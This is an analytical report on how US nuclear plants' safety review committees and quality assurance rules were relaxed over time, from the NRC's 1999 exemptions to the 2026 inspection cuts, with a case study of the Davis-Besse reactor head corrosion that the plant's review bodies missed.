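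NEI estimated that getting approval for such changes cost the industry more than $1 million a year. That is about $10,000 for each of roughly a hundred reactors, which is trivial for a nuclear plant. NEI's better argument was that some companies avoided improving their programs because asking for permission was too much trouble.

NEI wanted the NRC to use the test that 10 CFR 50.59 then applied to plant changes. A company would need approval only if its new quality assurance rule involved an unreviewed safety question or a change to the technical specifications.

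The NRC received comments on the petition from seventeen parties. Eleven were NEI and the licensees, who supported it. The other six were private citizens, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, and all opposed it. They argued, among other things, that companies should not have such broad authority, that ageing equipment needed more quality control, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor the effects of the changes.

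The NRC's executive director for operations gave the Commission the staff's response in *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute* (SECY-98-279; Travers, 1998). The staff agreed that the existing test was too strict but rejected NEI's replacement.

The staff's reason applies to review committees. An engineer can work out how a slower valve affects safety equipment, but nobody can say with certainty how a change in organisational responsibilities or training will affect it. If a company removed every outside member from its offsite board, the engineer filling in the 50.59 form could not calculate whether pumps would fail more often as a result. It would be convenient to answer "no increase", even though the effect was unknown. Travers warned that NEI's test could allow companies to reduce the independence of their quality inspectors without asking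 permission.

The same lack of evidence weakened the case for the existing rule. The staff conceded that neither it nor the industry had measured how much any individual quality assurance control added to safety. It believed, from qualitative judgement, that the contribution was positive. That is plausible, but it gave the staff little basis for judging a company's proposal to cut meetings from six a year to four.

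When the NRC published the petition, it also asked whether companies should be free to change the rules on safety review committees, which were moving out of the technical specifications, unless the change raised an unreviewed safety question. It noted that the public could request a hearing on either a licence change or an unreviewed safety question, so NEI's test might cancel the administrative advantage of moving the rules. NEI replied that one document should not have two change procedures. The NRC staff agreed and gave the committee rules no special protection.

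### The six exemptions of 1999

In 1999 the NRC revised 50.54(a), keeping the reduction-in-commitment test but listing six kinds of change that would no longer count as reductions. NRC staff estimated in their draft that this would save an average of 40 hours of paperwork per request.

| Change that no longer counts as a reduction | What it could mean for a review committee |
|---|---|
| Adopting a newer quality assurance standard that the NRC has approved | Following a newer edition of N18.7 |
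| Using an alternative or exception that the NRC has already approved in a safety evaluation, if the reasons for approval also apply to the plant | Copying another plant's arrangement for independent review |
| Replacing specific job titles with generic ones | "Senior manager responsible for maintenance" instead of a named post |
| Replacing detailed organisation charts with generic charts or a description | A simpler chart of who reports to whom |
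| Deleting text that duplicates a guide or standard the company has promised to follow | Removing a committee rule that also appears in N18.7 |
| Reorganising, if people with quality assurance duties keep enough authority and independence from cost and schedule | Moving the auditors to a different executive |

The exemptions for titles and charts are sensible. The exemption for newer standards was of little use for committee rules at the time, because the NRC did not endorse a newer edition of N18.7 until 2013.

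The second exemption matters most because it allows concessions to spread through the industry. If the NRC lets one company replace its offsite board with a few individual reviewers, another company can do the same without asking the NRC, if it decides for itself that the reasons for the approval apply to its own plant. Stricter practices don't spread this way, because adopting one at a single plant puts no pressure on the others.

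At first, companies could not simply rely on the NRC's past approvals because, according to Travers, its approval letters before 1997 did not explain why it had accepted a change. NRC staff offered to write the missing evaluations if licensees asked.

Two exemptions can also combine to remove a rule. A company might delete a rule about its board because N18.7 already contains it, and later adopt an exception to that part of N18.7, one the NRC had approved elsewhere. Each step could be legitimate, but the NRC would not have considered whether that particular plant needed the rule.

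Travers also proposed a second, voluntary rule that would go further. A company could change its quality assurance program however it liked if the program still met Appendix B and other regulations and still carried out safety functions moved from the technical specifications, including those of review committees. In return, the company would formally evaluate how well the program was working. A plant under such a rule would have had to keep its committees, but it could probably have changed their quorums and meeting schedules freely.

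### AmerGen's request for two plants

In 2007, AmerGen applied to delete all of section 6.5, which covered review and audit, from the technical specifications of Oyster Creek and Three Mile Island Unit 1. It said it did not need to relocate any of the rules, because the quality assurance report it shared with Exelon's plants already contained equivalent ones or made the old ones unnecessary.

The old section had three parts. The first required someone other than the author to review procedures, modifications, tests and several kinds of report, the second required a separate independent safety review, and the third covered audits. None was based on the onsite committee or the offsite board, which operated under company rules. AmerGen was therefore proposing to replace individual reviewers required by the licence with committees described in company documents.

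The company compared the old and new rules in a long table. It rated most of the technical review and audit rules "Equivalent", but gave that rating to none of the entries on independent safety review. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Old technical specifications | AmerGen's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety review | A person or group without direct responsibility for the work | Review by the onsite committee and offsite board |
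| Summaries of audit reports | Independent safety review | No such review, though serious findings go to the chief nuclear officer |
| Special reviews requested by the site's vice president | A knowledgeable person or group performs them | Corrective action program |
| Unplanned radioactive releases | A knowledgeable person or group reviews every one | Corrective action program, with more senior review of significant events |
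| Changes to the security plan | Review by someone other than the author | A company procedure requires review by the director of nuclear security and approval by the onsite committee |
| Deadline for audit reports | 30 days at Oyster Creek, 60 at Three Mile Island | A company procedure gives 30 days, or longer if an audit director approves |
| Extra audits that the chief nuclear officer thinks appropriate | Listed explicitly | Implied by the officer's authority |

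The loss of the separate safety review was smaller than it sounds. The old rules allowed the reviewer to come from the same organisation as the people who had done the work, and to read a 50.59 evaluation after the plant had made the change. AmerGen's onsite committee, which included several disciplines, read the evaluation before the change. But most of the committee's members worked for the site's management, and the old reviewer had at least provided a second check.

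The security and audit entries show a less obvious loss. AmerGen conceded that the quality assurance report did not specifically require an independent review of security plan changes and set no deadline in days for audit reports. Those details were in company procedures. The 50.54(a) test applies to changes in the program description that the NRC has accepted, so a company can usually rewrite a procedure under that description as long as the description stays true. The audit deadline would therefore have bypassed the quality assurance report and moved from the licence to a procedure that one director could waive.

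AmerGen said the result was "an equivalent level of regulatory control". For the rules that really were in the quality assurance report, that was a fair description of enforcement, because the NRC can still cite a company for breaking its program, but the procedure for changing those rules was not equivalent.

The NRC staff did not accept the plan as written. AmerGen had asked for approval by November 2008, but the application was still pending the following February, and by then Exelon Generation had replaced AmerGen as the applicant. According to Exelon's *Supplement to License Amendment Request* (2009), the NRC said in a teleconference on 2 February that Administrative Letter 95-06 required licensees to relocate the text verbatim. Exelon agreed to copy all of section 6.5 into its quality assurance report before deleting it from the technical specifications. It also dropped the argument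 that the independent safety review was redundant.

The staff's reading of the letter, as Exelon reported it, was stricter than the text. The letter recommended moving requirements intact as the simpler course, but it accepted some alternatives. The staff still had good reason to object, because the letter was about moving requirements and AmerGen wanted to abolish one. AmerGen had followed the simpler course in 2004, when its *Technical Specification Change Request No. 304/320* proposed moving the rules for an independent onsite safety review group intact. The NRC issued those amendments that November.

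Moving the rules verbatim would preserve the separate safety review and the audit deadlines, but would leave two overlapping sets of rules in one document. It would not protect the review or the deadlines permanently. If Exelon still thought the review was redundant, it could later ask the NRC to approve removing it as a reduction in commitment, and this time there would be no public notice.

### Whether the exchange was worth it

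The NRC was right that the licence contained too much detail. AmerGen's application also asked for permission to correct "setporint" to "setpoint" and to reprint several figures that had become hard to read. An earlier version of Oyster Creek's specifications, in the NRC's files, made the vice president of each division of GPU Nuclear Corporation responsible for technical reviews. By 2007 the specifications gave that responsibility to the director of each department. Requiring a licence amendment for a change like that made nobody near the plant safer, and it took staff away from more useful work.

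The NRC's claim that other controls would take over is only partly convincing. Appendix B remains binding, but it doesn't require an offsite board, let alone one where line managers are a minority. Only the company's own promise protects those features, and the company is the first to judge whether a change weakens that promise. The events that led to the 1983 rule are a reason for caution.

Sharing a quality assurance program among stations is efficient, but it makes each rule matter more, because any rule, good or bad, applies to every station at once. In a filing with the NRC, Exelon and AmerGen proposed a single quality assurance report for ten nuclear stations. Under the old system, a company that wanted to weaken its review committees at ten stations would have had to amend the licence for each of them.

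It is hard to know how often the public would have used the chance to object. Few people care about the quorum of a review committee, although six private citizens did write to the NRC about a petition on quality assurance paperwork. A company may also decide against proposing a change because it knows the change will be published, and hearing records would not show this.

It would have been better to keep a few lines in the technical specifications: that both bodies exist, whom they advise, that line managers may not form a majority of the offsite board's quorum, and that the onsite committee must report a disagreement with the plant manager. Job titles, record-keeping and most deadlines could have moved to the quality assurance program. Companies would rarely have needed to amend so short a text, and an attempt to weaken it would have been easy to spot. But even these rules failed the NRC's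 own test for what stays in the specifications, because they do not prevent an immediate threat to the public.

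## Industry and NRC efforts to reduce review requirements

Plants kept much the same duties when the committee rules moved from the licence to a different document. Later proposals would reduce those duties. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) suggested ending the legal requirement for an offsite board, and Exelon got the NRC's permission to audit its onsite committees less often. In 2026 the NRC cut its own inspections and proposed two large packages of rule changes.

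### NEI's plan for the offsite board

The plan is in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *EB 16-23*, one of a series of "efficiency bulletins" for plant operators. It appears to date from 2016, based on its number. NEI calls the board an offsite review committee and would change it in three phases. The first would remove the formal licensing requirement for the board. The other two would scale the board to what a company needs to meet CO.4, "Corporate Independent Oversight", one of the performance objectives that INPO uses in its evaluations.

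NEI says it wants efficient external oversight that gives "an accurate picture of plant performance". It argues that companies could then plan and target the board's work better.

Under NEI's proposal, outside oversight would continue because a company would still have to satisfy INPO. The main difference would be in enforcement. The NRC can cite a company that skips a board meeting its quality assurance program requires. After the first phase, that requirement would be gone, and only INPO could object to a skipped meeting.

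The first phase would need a licence amendment at any plant that still had its board's rules in the technical specifications. At other plants, deleting a review body would very likely count as a reduction in commitment, unless one of the 1999 exemptions applied.

NEI's abstract of the bulletin doesn't mention any company carrying out the plan or any NRC approval of it. It is therefore evidence of what the industry's association wanted, but not evidence that plants did it.

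A company that saw no need for approval could also have changed its board first and told the NRC later. Exelon (2022) is a notice of this kind. Sent in January 2022, it summarizes changes to the company's quality assurance program that had taken effect the previous June. Exelon had judged that none of them reduced its commitments. The changes clarified which corporate department handled procurement engineering, adopted newer rules for accepting calibration and testing laboratories, and corrected some section numbers.

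None of those changes concerned a review committee. But the NRC received the summary eight months after the changes took effect. Someone tracing what happened to offsite boards across the industry would have to read such filings for each company and year.

### Exelon's longer audit intervals

Exelon's audits are a firmer example of loosening. In December 2019 the company asked to change the quality assurance program for twelve nuclear stations to allow more time between internal audits, and accepted that this was a reduction in commitment. Three of the stations, Calvert Cliffs, Ginna and Nine Mile Point, had earlier belonged to Constellation Energy Nuclear Group. The NRC approved the change eleven months after the application, in its *Review of Quality Assurance Program Changes* (2020).

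The change covered twenty subjects, including operations, maintenance, training, fire protection, compliance with the technical specifications, and the onsite committee itself.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum interval | 24 months | 36 months |
| Maximum with the 25 percent grace period | 30 months | 45 months |
| Audits in 12 years at the maximum interval, without grace | 6 | 4 |
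| Evaluation to decide whether extra audits are necessary | No yearly requirement | Once every calendar year |

The difference from older practice is even larger for staff training and compliance with the technical specifications, where Exelon could now wait three times as long as the NRC's 1978 guide allows, or nearly four times as long with the grace period.

In return, Exelon promised the yearly evaluation. It also said it would analyse each area's performance within two years of the last audit, using data from inside and outside the company and considering any changes in responsibilities, resources or management. If it found a weakness, it would plan a review "at the earliest possible opportunity". Audits that specific regulations require, such as those of security and emergency preparedness, stayed on their own schedules.

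NRC staff compared the proposal with NQA-1-2015, an edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality assurance standard. The NRC had endorsed that edition for the design and construction of plants, and it did not apply to Exelon's stations. But it also requires operating plants to audit each area every two years. For "well-established activities," the company may extend the interval one year at a time, to a maximum of four years. Each extension depends on a yearly evaluation and objective evidence that the work is satisfactory.

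Exelon's version differs slightly in that its normal maximum is 36 months, and the yearly evaluation determines whether an area needs extra attention sooner. The NRC did describe the extension as contingent on the results of those evaluations. But if there were little evidence about an area, the standard would require the company to audit at two years because it could not show that the work was satisfactory, while Exelon's wording could let it wait until the third year because nothing had shown that an extra audit was necessary.

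That is a particular problem for the onsite committee. An evaluator can count failed repairs or overdue training, but a committee that approves everything with little discussion produces tidy minutes and no obvious failures, so a yearly check of performance data would probably miss the problem. An auditor who attended a meeting would be more likely to notice that nobody asked any questions.

### The NRC's refusal to extend the approval

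Exelon had developed the details of its request with an industry forum on nuclear quality, and it wanted other companies to benefit. It wrote in its application that after approval "the industry will be able to implement this alternate approach" through changes under 10 CFR 50.54(a), and it asked the NRC to acknowledge this in the approval.

The NRC staff refused. They said Exelon's program was not a standard, so the 1999 exemption for newer standards did not apply. The exemption for copying another plant's exception did not automatically apply either, because the staff had based the approval partly on the contents of Exelon's program, the company's well-established activities and the yearly evaluations. Other licensees would still have to decide whether a similar change to their own programs needed approval.

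The refusal makes copying riskier but does not rule it out. A company with a similar program and the same yearly evaluations could argue that the NRC's reasons also applied to it, but if an inspector disagreed, the company could not cite the Exelon letter as permission. Likewise, under NEI's plan for the offsite board, if one company won approval to drop its board, the others could not assume that the approval covered them.

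Exelon's marked-up program also included changes to supplier audits, which the company had decided did not need approval. The NRC staff did not review those changes, so the agency's approval of the longer intervals does not mean that it agreed with everything else in the document.

### Fewer inspection hours

The NRC is now changing its rules and inspections on a much larger scale. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to modernise the agency. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which the NRC says requires a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

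The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes SECY-26-0014, an NRC staff paper on inspections. Together with changes approved the year before, the paper's proposals would cut annual inspection hours, apparently for each plant, by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245.

The Commission has since revised the inspection program, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. NEI says the changes cut direct inspection by about 40 percent in total, leaving more than 1,200 hours a year. Inspectors will spend more time at a plant if its performance warrants it, and at least two resident inspectors will still work full time at every operating plant.

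The staff recommended dropping some inspection procedures, moving their most risk-significant parts into others, and checking smaller samples under some of the procedures that remained. The changes affect problem identification and resolution, in which inspectors check how well a plant finds and corrects its own faults. Review committees get much of their information from the same process. Neither the American Nuclear Society nor NEI mentions the committees, so it is unclear from the figures whether inspectors will read fewer of their minutes.

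The staff based the smaller samples partly on risk insights and the performance of the whole US fleet. Good results across the fleet are a fair reason to inspect less overall, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular plant is getting worse. The extra inspection hours for poor performers will help only if somebody notices the decline first.

### Appendix T and the September proposal

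The July 2026 proposal that would change 10 CFR 50.59 would also add an Appendix T to Part 50, as a voluntary alternative to the quality assurance criteria in Appendix B. The NRC says the new criteria would be performance-based and would give explicit directions for matching controls to each piece of equipment's contribution to safety and risk. They would use terms and methods common in other industries. In some cases, the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers.

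The agency has described the eligible companies in two ways. The proposed rule's summary refers to "applicants, who meet certain conditions", but in a press release the NRC (2026) says that "licensees" could choose the new framework. If only applicants could use Appendix T, it would mainly affect plants that do not yet have a licence, rather than existing ones.

The NRC's summary of Appendix T does not mention review committees. Appendix B does not require them, so replacing it with Appendix T would not by itself release a plant from a promise to keep an offsite board.

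The NRC estimates that the July proposal would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or about $802 million at a 7 percent discount rate. This estimate covers the whole package, including construction, emergency planning and fuel enrichment, so it doesn't indicate what lighter quality assurance alone would save.

The September proposal on operational oversight has its own docket and title, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight". It would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. gHale lists ten changes, none of which names a review committee. Three are close to the committees' work:

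- clarifying the rules for reporting defects and noncompliance;
- updating the rules for reporting non-emergency events;
- reducing routine reporting and record-keeping.

The second item could affect the committees indirectly, because their duties often refer to events "reportable to the NRC". If the NRC shortened the list of reportable events, fewer would go to a committee automatically, even if the company didn't change its committee rules. gHale's description of the item is too general to show whether the list would get shorter or longer. A company could avoid the problem by specifying in its own program which events it wants reviewed.

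Neither package was final when gHale reported on the NRC's rulemaking in late October. The NRC's first two public meetings on the July package covered quality assurance, among other topics, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). Marlin (2026), who summarised that article on a forum for nuclear workers, said a final rule was expected in December.

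The September package is further behind. The White House office that reviews federal regulations received it on 17 July (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). PRIA's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes*, on a site that tracks regulations, gives 9 November as the deadline for public comments.

### The case for cutting

An offsite board uses a lot of senior people's time. Suppose nine members each spend three days at a plant twice a year, with two days of reading before each visit. That comes to 90 working days a year, not counting the time plant managers spend preparing presentations and answering questions.

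Some of this work overlaps with other reviews. In a single year, a maintenance manager might explain the same overdue repairs to company auditors, the offsite board, an INPO team and an NRC inspector. If all four reach the same conclusion, the last review may have added little, and the manager has had less time for the repairs.

Fixed duties can also produce meetings of little value. The older technical specifications required boards to review evaluations of completed changes, and a board that spends a morning on forty routine ones has less time to visit the pump room. With more freedom, the company could send two pump specialists for a week instead of bringing all nine members for three days.

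NEI also argues more broadly that many of the original rules reflected the needs of the 1970s and 1980s, and that NRC oversight should take account of the industry's sustained high performance since then. This is a reasonable argument for reconsidering old rules, but it is less convincing as a reason to remove a particular check, because the checks may have contributed to that performance.

### The case against

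INPO's evaluations of plants are confidential, so if INPO's standard were the only one, outsiders could not tell whether a company had met it. The loss of public information would be limited, because boards do not normally publish their minutes either. But outsiders can now at least read a company's quality assurance program on the NRC's website and see what it has promised, such as how many line managers may count towards the board's quorum.

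Letting INPO decide how much offsite review is enough would also create a problem of independence, because the industry would both set the standard and judge whether its members met it. The NRC could still inspect plants, but it would have no rule on offsite review to enforce.

The argument about duplication is weaker when several checks shrink together. For illustration, suppose that a company's auditors, its offsite board and NRC inspectors each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a certain weakness in a given year. If their chances are independent, the weakness gets past all three 12.5 percent of the time:

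0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If each chance falls to 30 percent, the weakness gets past all three about 34 percent of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

Each check has become 40 percent less likely to find the weakness, but the chance that all of them miss it has nearly tripled. The real chances are unknown, and cutting hours by 40 percent does not necessarily reduce what inspectors find by 40 percent. The checks are also not fully independent, because they rely on many of the same plant records. All of them may therefore miss an unrecorded problem, no matter how many hours go into them.

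The combined effect is easy to overlook because the changes came years apart. When NRC staff approved Exelon's longer audit intervals in 2020, they could not have considered an inspection cut that came in 2026. A decision to relax one check can be sensible at the time but look worse after someone else relaxes another.

Auditing less often to save money is easier to defend for work that produces good performance data than for the review committees. While the NRC is reducing its inspections, it would be better to keep auditing the onsite committee every two years. Companies could also have much of the flexibility NEI wants without removing the offsite board from their enforceable commitments. The program could require a board on which line managers are a minority and let the board choose most of its own agenda.

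## Davis-Besse: how the review bodies missed a corroding reactor head

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, several independent checks detected signs of the same leak over a period of years, but none led the plant to find it. On 5 March 2002, during repairs to the reactor vessel, staff discovered that acid had eaten a hole through its steel lid. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

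FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) ran the plant. It had a company nuclear review board, quality assurance auditors, a corrective action review board and, until 2000, an independent safety engineering group.

### How the steel disappeared

The reactor vessel head is a domed steel lid bolted to the top of the vessel. At Davis-Besse, 69 narrow tubes called nozzles pass through it, and most carry the equipment that moves the control rods. The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack after years in hot, pressurised water.

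That water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks through a crack, it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry boric acid crystals do little harm to steel, but a wet, concentrated solution corrodes it much faster. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests had shown that such a solution could remove about 4 inches of steel a year. A leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure could cause corrosion this fast.

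Many people at Davis-Besse believed the heat of the reactor head would keep any deposits dry. At nozzle 3, near the centre of the head, a long crack let coolant through. FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) describes a cavity about 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. The cavity went through the full 6.63 inches of structural steel, leaving only the stainless steel liner, about 0.3 inches thick on average, to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

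The liner was not designed for that job. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing its coolant. FENOC's analysis indicated that the head was not expected to fail in the condition workers found it in, but nobody had known that the plant was depending on the liner.

Even the discovery of the corrosion was partly luck. The plant was checking its nozzles for cracks at the NRC's request and had started to repair nozzle 3. When workers withdrew the machining equipment, the nozzle tipped over, so they looked at the metal around it.

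### The warning signs

Insulation and a steel service structure covered the head. Workers had to inspect and clean it through openings of about 5 by 7 inches around the edge, and they could not see the centre. In 1996 an engineer estimated that they could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the surface this way.

The main dates come from the NRC task force and from FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a presentation on why the company missed the damage.

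| Date | Sign or proposal | What the plant did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | Staff propose large access openings in the service structure | Cancelled the proposal in 1992, citing better cameras and successful cleaning |
| 1992 | Boric acid from a leaking flange coats the air coolers in the containment building | Kept running for about a year, by which time more than an inch of metal had corroded |
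| May 1994 | Staff propose the access openings again | Deferred them at least 11 times |
| 1996 | Rust-coloured deposits on the head | Left some in place and kept the problem report open for nearly three years |
| Spring 1998 | Fist-sized lumps on the head, with more red and brown material | Blamed old leaks from flanges above the head |
| September 1998 | Nuts missing from a leaking valve after acid attack | Later gave some staff an hour's training on boric acid |
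| From November 1998 | Boric acid fouls the air coolers again | Cleaned them 28 times by May 2001 |
| May to November 1999 | Rust clogs the filters on the radiation monitors, and a laboratory points to a steam leak | Installed extra air filters and obtained a looser licence rule on the monitors |
| April 2000 | Large, lava-like deposits flow from the openings around the head | Washed off part of the material and restarted |
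| September to November 2001 | Filters still clog, at times within a day or two | Moved the sampling point and removed the iodine cartridges |

Staff had an innocent explanation for each sign. They attributed the deposits to leaking flanges, the fouled coolers to relief valves, and the iron on the filters to Magnaflux, a product used to find cracks in metal. The explanations became harder to believe after May 1999, when the plant repaired the relief valves and the fouling continued.

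After that repair, the total leak rate was between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute. This was above its old level but well below the licence limit of 1 gallon a minute for leaks of unknown origin, so it did not force anyone to act. The licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. If the plant had traced the leak to a nozzle, it would have had to shut down immediately. The plant could keep running while the source was unknown, and no rule set a deadline for finding it.

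### What reached the onsite committee

The onsite committee barely appears in the investigators' accounts. It is missing from FENOC's presentation and from the task force's discussion of safety oversight at the plant. The most likely explanation is that the committee was seldom asked to make a decision about the leak.

FENOC found that the plant had become less strict about when a problem needed a detailed safety analysis. In later years, staff did not apply that analysis to the air coolers, the monitor filters or the boric acid on the head. In May 1998 they decided to run the plant without repairing a leaking valve, and they did no safety evaluation. The committee had nothing to review when there was no written evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59.

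A few related proposals would normally have gone to such a committee. One was the company's 1999 request to relax the licence rule on leak detection. Davis-Besse had two sets of radiation monitors that could detect a leak, and clogged filters kept putting them out of service. Under the old rule, the plant had six hours to shut down if it lost both sets. The NRC granted the request that November.

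This request was reasonable in a narrow sense, since the plant had other ways to detect leaks, but any reviewer could have asked what was clogging the filters. The NRC staff approved the change without getting an answer, so a committee of plant managers might not have insisted on one either. The managers would also have shared the general belief at Davis-Besse that dry boric acid was harmless.

### The company nuclear review board

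The offsite board did hear about the symptoms. According to FENOC's timeline, the board was told in July 1999 that the time between cleanings would increase because the level of Magnaflux was falling. This news was reassuring but probably wrong. In November an independent laboratory concluded that the particles had probably come from a steam source. The timeline does not show whether the board heard that result.

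By 2001 the board had a better explanation, noting that an active leak of reactor coolant was fouling the air coolers. The NRC task force gave the board little credit for this, because the plant's staff already knew. A more useful recommendation would have set a deadline for finding the source of the leak, or advised against another restart until the plant had found it.

The timing of the board's meetings made it less likely to catch the corrosion. At a public meeting on 15 August 2002, FENOC's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said that the board met routinely but typically not at the plant while staff were doing work such as boric acid inspections, because "you're too busy with outage" (transcript in NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting*, 2002).

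The head is accessible only when the reactor is shut down. A board that stays away during outages can only read about the head's condition, and it misses the period when the pressure to finish on time is greatest. Myers thought an outage would probably be a good time to bring in some members to assess the plant's programmes, and added that few other companies were likely to be doing so.

Myers also told the NRC that Darrell Eisenhut had assessed the board and that the company would probably make some changes to it. The NRC later reviewed seven management assessments, including an evaluation of the board dated two days before the meeting, presumably Eisenhut's. It judged that the seven together were deep and broad enough to support corrective action.

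FENOC had meanwhile used a member of the board, John B. Martin, to help assess management decisions for its first investigation. Martin knew the company and could start quickly, but he was not the ideal person to judge why the warnings had failed, because the board's performance also needed explaining.

### The safety engineering group

At the August meeting, executives were vague about when the plant had an independent safety engineering group. Myers said there wasn't one. Steve Loehlein, who led the company's investigation, thought it had existed in 1987. A colleague, Mario DeStefano, then described reviews it had done in the late 1990s.

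According to the NRC task force, the plant set up the group after losing its auxiliary feedwater in 1985 and disbanded it in 2000, when quality assurance took over its functions. The group therefore existed for most of the period in which the warning signs appeared.

It was less independent than the NRC originally intended. At first it reported to the nuclear engineering manager, whose department's work it would often have needed to criticise. The company improved this in 1993 by moving it under the director of nuclear assurance.

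In August 1999 the group reviewed the plant's response to the leak and concluded that it was appropriate overall. But it found that nobody really took responsibility for the procedure on managing leaks, and it questioned how staff had classified the leak rate. The task force saw no improvement as a result. In the next outage, the plant searched for leaks less thoroughly than before.

The group had another chance shortly before the 2000 outage, when managers wanted to postpone the access openings until the fourteenth refuelling outage, two outages later. DeStefano told the NRC that the group was visibly uneasy and asked whether the work could be done in the twelfth or thirteenth, but eventually agreed that the openings did not have to be made right away. Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel for the plant, said that even this group "had a production focus", and DeStefano accepted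 that this was true in this instance.

This was probably the best opportunity any of the review bodies had to catch the corrosion. The openings would have let people see and clean the centre of the head, where the damage was. The group's doubt was correct and came early enough to matter. If it had put a formal objection in writing, a senior executive would at least have had to answer it. Instead, managers could record that the independent engineers had agreed.

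### Quality assurance

Quality assurance gave managers one accurate warning and one badly mistaken reassurance.

The plant was warned in about 1999 that its investigations into the causes of problems were poor, that many problems came back, and that staff were not tracking trends. All three criticisms applied to the leak. Myers told the NRC that "as a senior team we didn't do much with" the warning.

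A good deal of boric acid was still on the reactor head after the 2000 outage, but the auditors' report after that outage praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the head and said that engineers had shown "noteworthy persistence" in making sure it was thorough. The auditors later told the NRC task force that they had based their finding on the plant's written problem report. They had not looked at the head, observed the cleaning or watched the videotapes.

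The tapes would have been hard to misread. In them, astonished workers described "mountains" and "piles" of material, and in places the camera got stuck in it. Later footage showed deposits still near the centre after the wash. The auditors could have seen this by watching the tapes for an afternoon, without special access or expertise.

A false finding like this can do more harm than no audit, because anyone who later asked about the head could be shown an independent report that it was clean. The finding would also have misled an offsite board that relied on audit results.

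### The corrective action review board

The corrective action program should have brought the evidence together. Staff wrote reports about the deposits, the filters and the coolers. FENOC examined 22 of these reports and found that staff had generally classified them at a low level that did not require a root cause analysis, and that nobody had considered what they meant together.

The low classification also kept these reports away from senior reviewers. Davis-Besse's corrective action review board concentrated on the more serious reports, and Loehlein told the NRC he thought it met about once a month. At Beaver Valley, another of the company's plants, the equivalent board met weekly when Loehlein was a member and looked at many lower-level reports to check whether staff had classified them correctly.

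The Davis-Besse board could therefore correct a poor investigation of a problem that everyone already took seriously, but it could not easily find a serious problem that someone had called minor. Myers said the board had also lacked performance indicators and had not always been chaired by a director. A stronger chair would have made little difference if the board still never received the relevant reports.

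Some problems never entered the system. Engineers told the task force that the person who reported a problem often had to fix it, which discouraged reporting. They had little spare time, because the engineering staff had fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. The plant also had an ombudsman for employees' concerns. Someone raised the incomplete cleaning of the head in 2000, but the task force found that the ombudsman had apparently not processed it as a concern.

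### The 2001 letters to the NRC

The last chance to find the cavity earlier came in the second half of 2001. Inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found severe cracks running around several nozzles, which could have caused a nozzle to break off. In August the NRC asked the plants most susceptible to such cracking, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

FENOC wanted to wait for its refuelling outage in spring 2002 to inspect the nozzles. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, and the company sent more information to support its case. The two sides agreed that FENOC would shut the plant down on 16 February 2002, take extra precautions until then, and inspect every nozzle during the outage.

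The company's case depended partly on what its letters told the NRC about past inspections of the head, and the task force found several problems with the quality of the plant's written information. Neither the task force's discussion of oversight nor FENOC's presentation describes either committee reviewing the letters before the company sent them.

The usual rules would not necessarily have required either committee to review the letters. Constellation's list of duties, for example, doesn't include reviewing answers to NRC bulletins. Yet these letters were about whether the reactor could safely keep running, which is more important than most procedure changes. A rule that the onsite committee must check the facts in any letter defending continued operation would have put the head's history before the committee, but it would have worked only if someone had compared the letters with the videotapes.

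In 2005 the NRC fined FENOC $5.45 million for violations associated with the damage.

### What the investigators blamed

FENOC's main conclusion was that managers had focused on production from the mid-1990s and had done the minimum the regulations required. Staff came to treat a problem as harmless until someone proved otherwise. The company also blamed poor use of the corrective action program, a failure to apply what the industry already knew, and a failure to follow the plant's boric acid procedure. It acknowledged that bonuses for senior people rewarded production more than safety.

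The NRC task force agreed with much of this and concluded that the event was preventable, but it also faulted the industry and the NRC for failing to follow up on experience at other plants. The NRC had known about the clogged filters and fouled coolers for years but had not put the evidence together. Its senior resident inspector learned of deposits on the head in 2000 but did not tell a supervisor or follow up. NRC managers regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and were busy with plants that worried them more.

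GAO concentrated on the NRC. It faulted the agency's inspections and assessments for giving an incomplete picture of the plant, and criticised how the agency decided to let the reactor run into February 2002.

FENOC argued in its presentation that the plant's written programmes would have prevented serious damage if people had followed them. The task force, however, thought the boric acid procedure lacked adequate guidance, and the procedure did not list the nozzle material as a likely place for leaks until May 2002. FENOC was right on the narrow point, because the procedure did require staff to remove boric acid from the head, and a clean head would have been much easier to inspect. But people are more likely to skip a step when the procedure does not explain the reason for it.

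### Could the plant have foreseen the damage?

FENOC initially explained that its staff had considered a nozzle leak unlikely. They expected nozzles to crack eventually, but thought it would happen at older plants first. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC replied that unacceptable events always have a low probability, and that the plant had behaved as though this one "can't happen".

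A later report by the consultancy Exponent, which FENOC used in an insurance claim, made a stronger version of the argument. Its account of how the damage developed conflicted with FENOC's own technical investigation. The account implied that the damage would have been hard to foresee, and that the plant might not have identified the leak before the 2000 outage even if it had cleaned the head.

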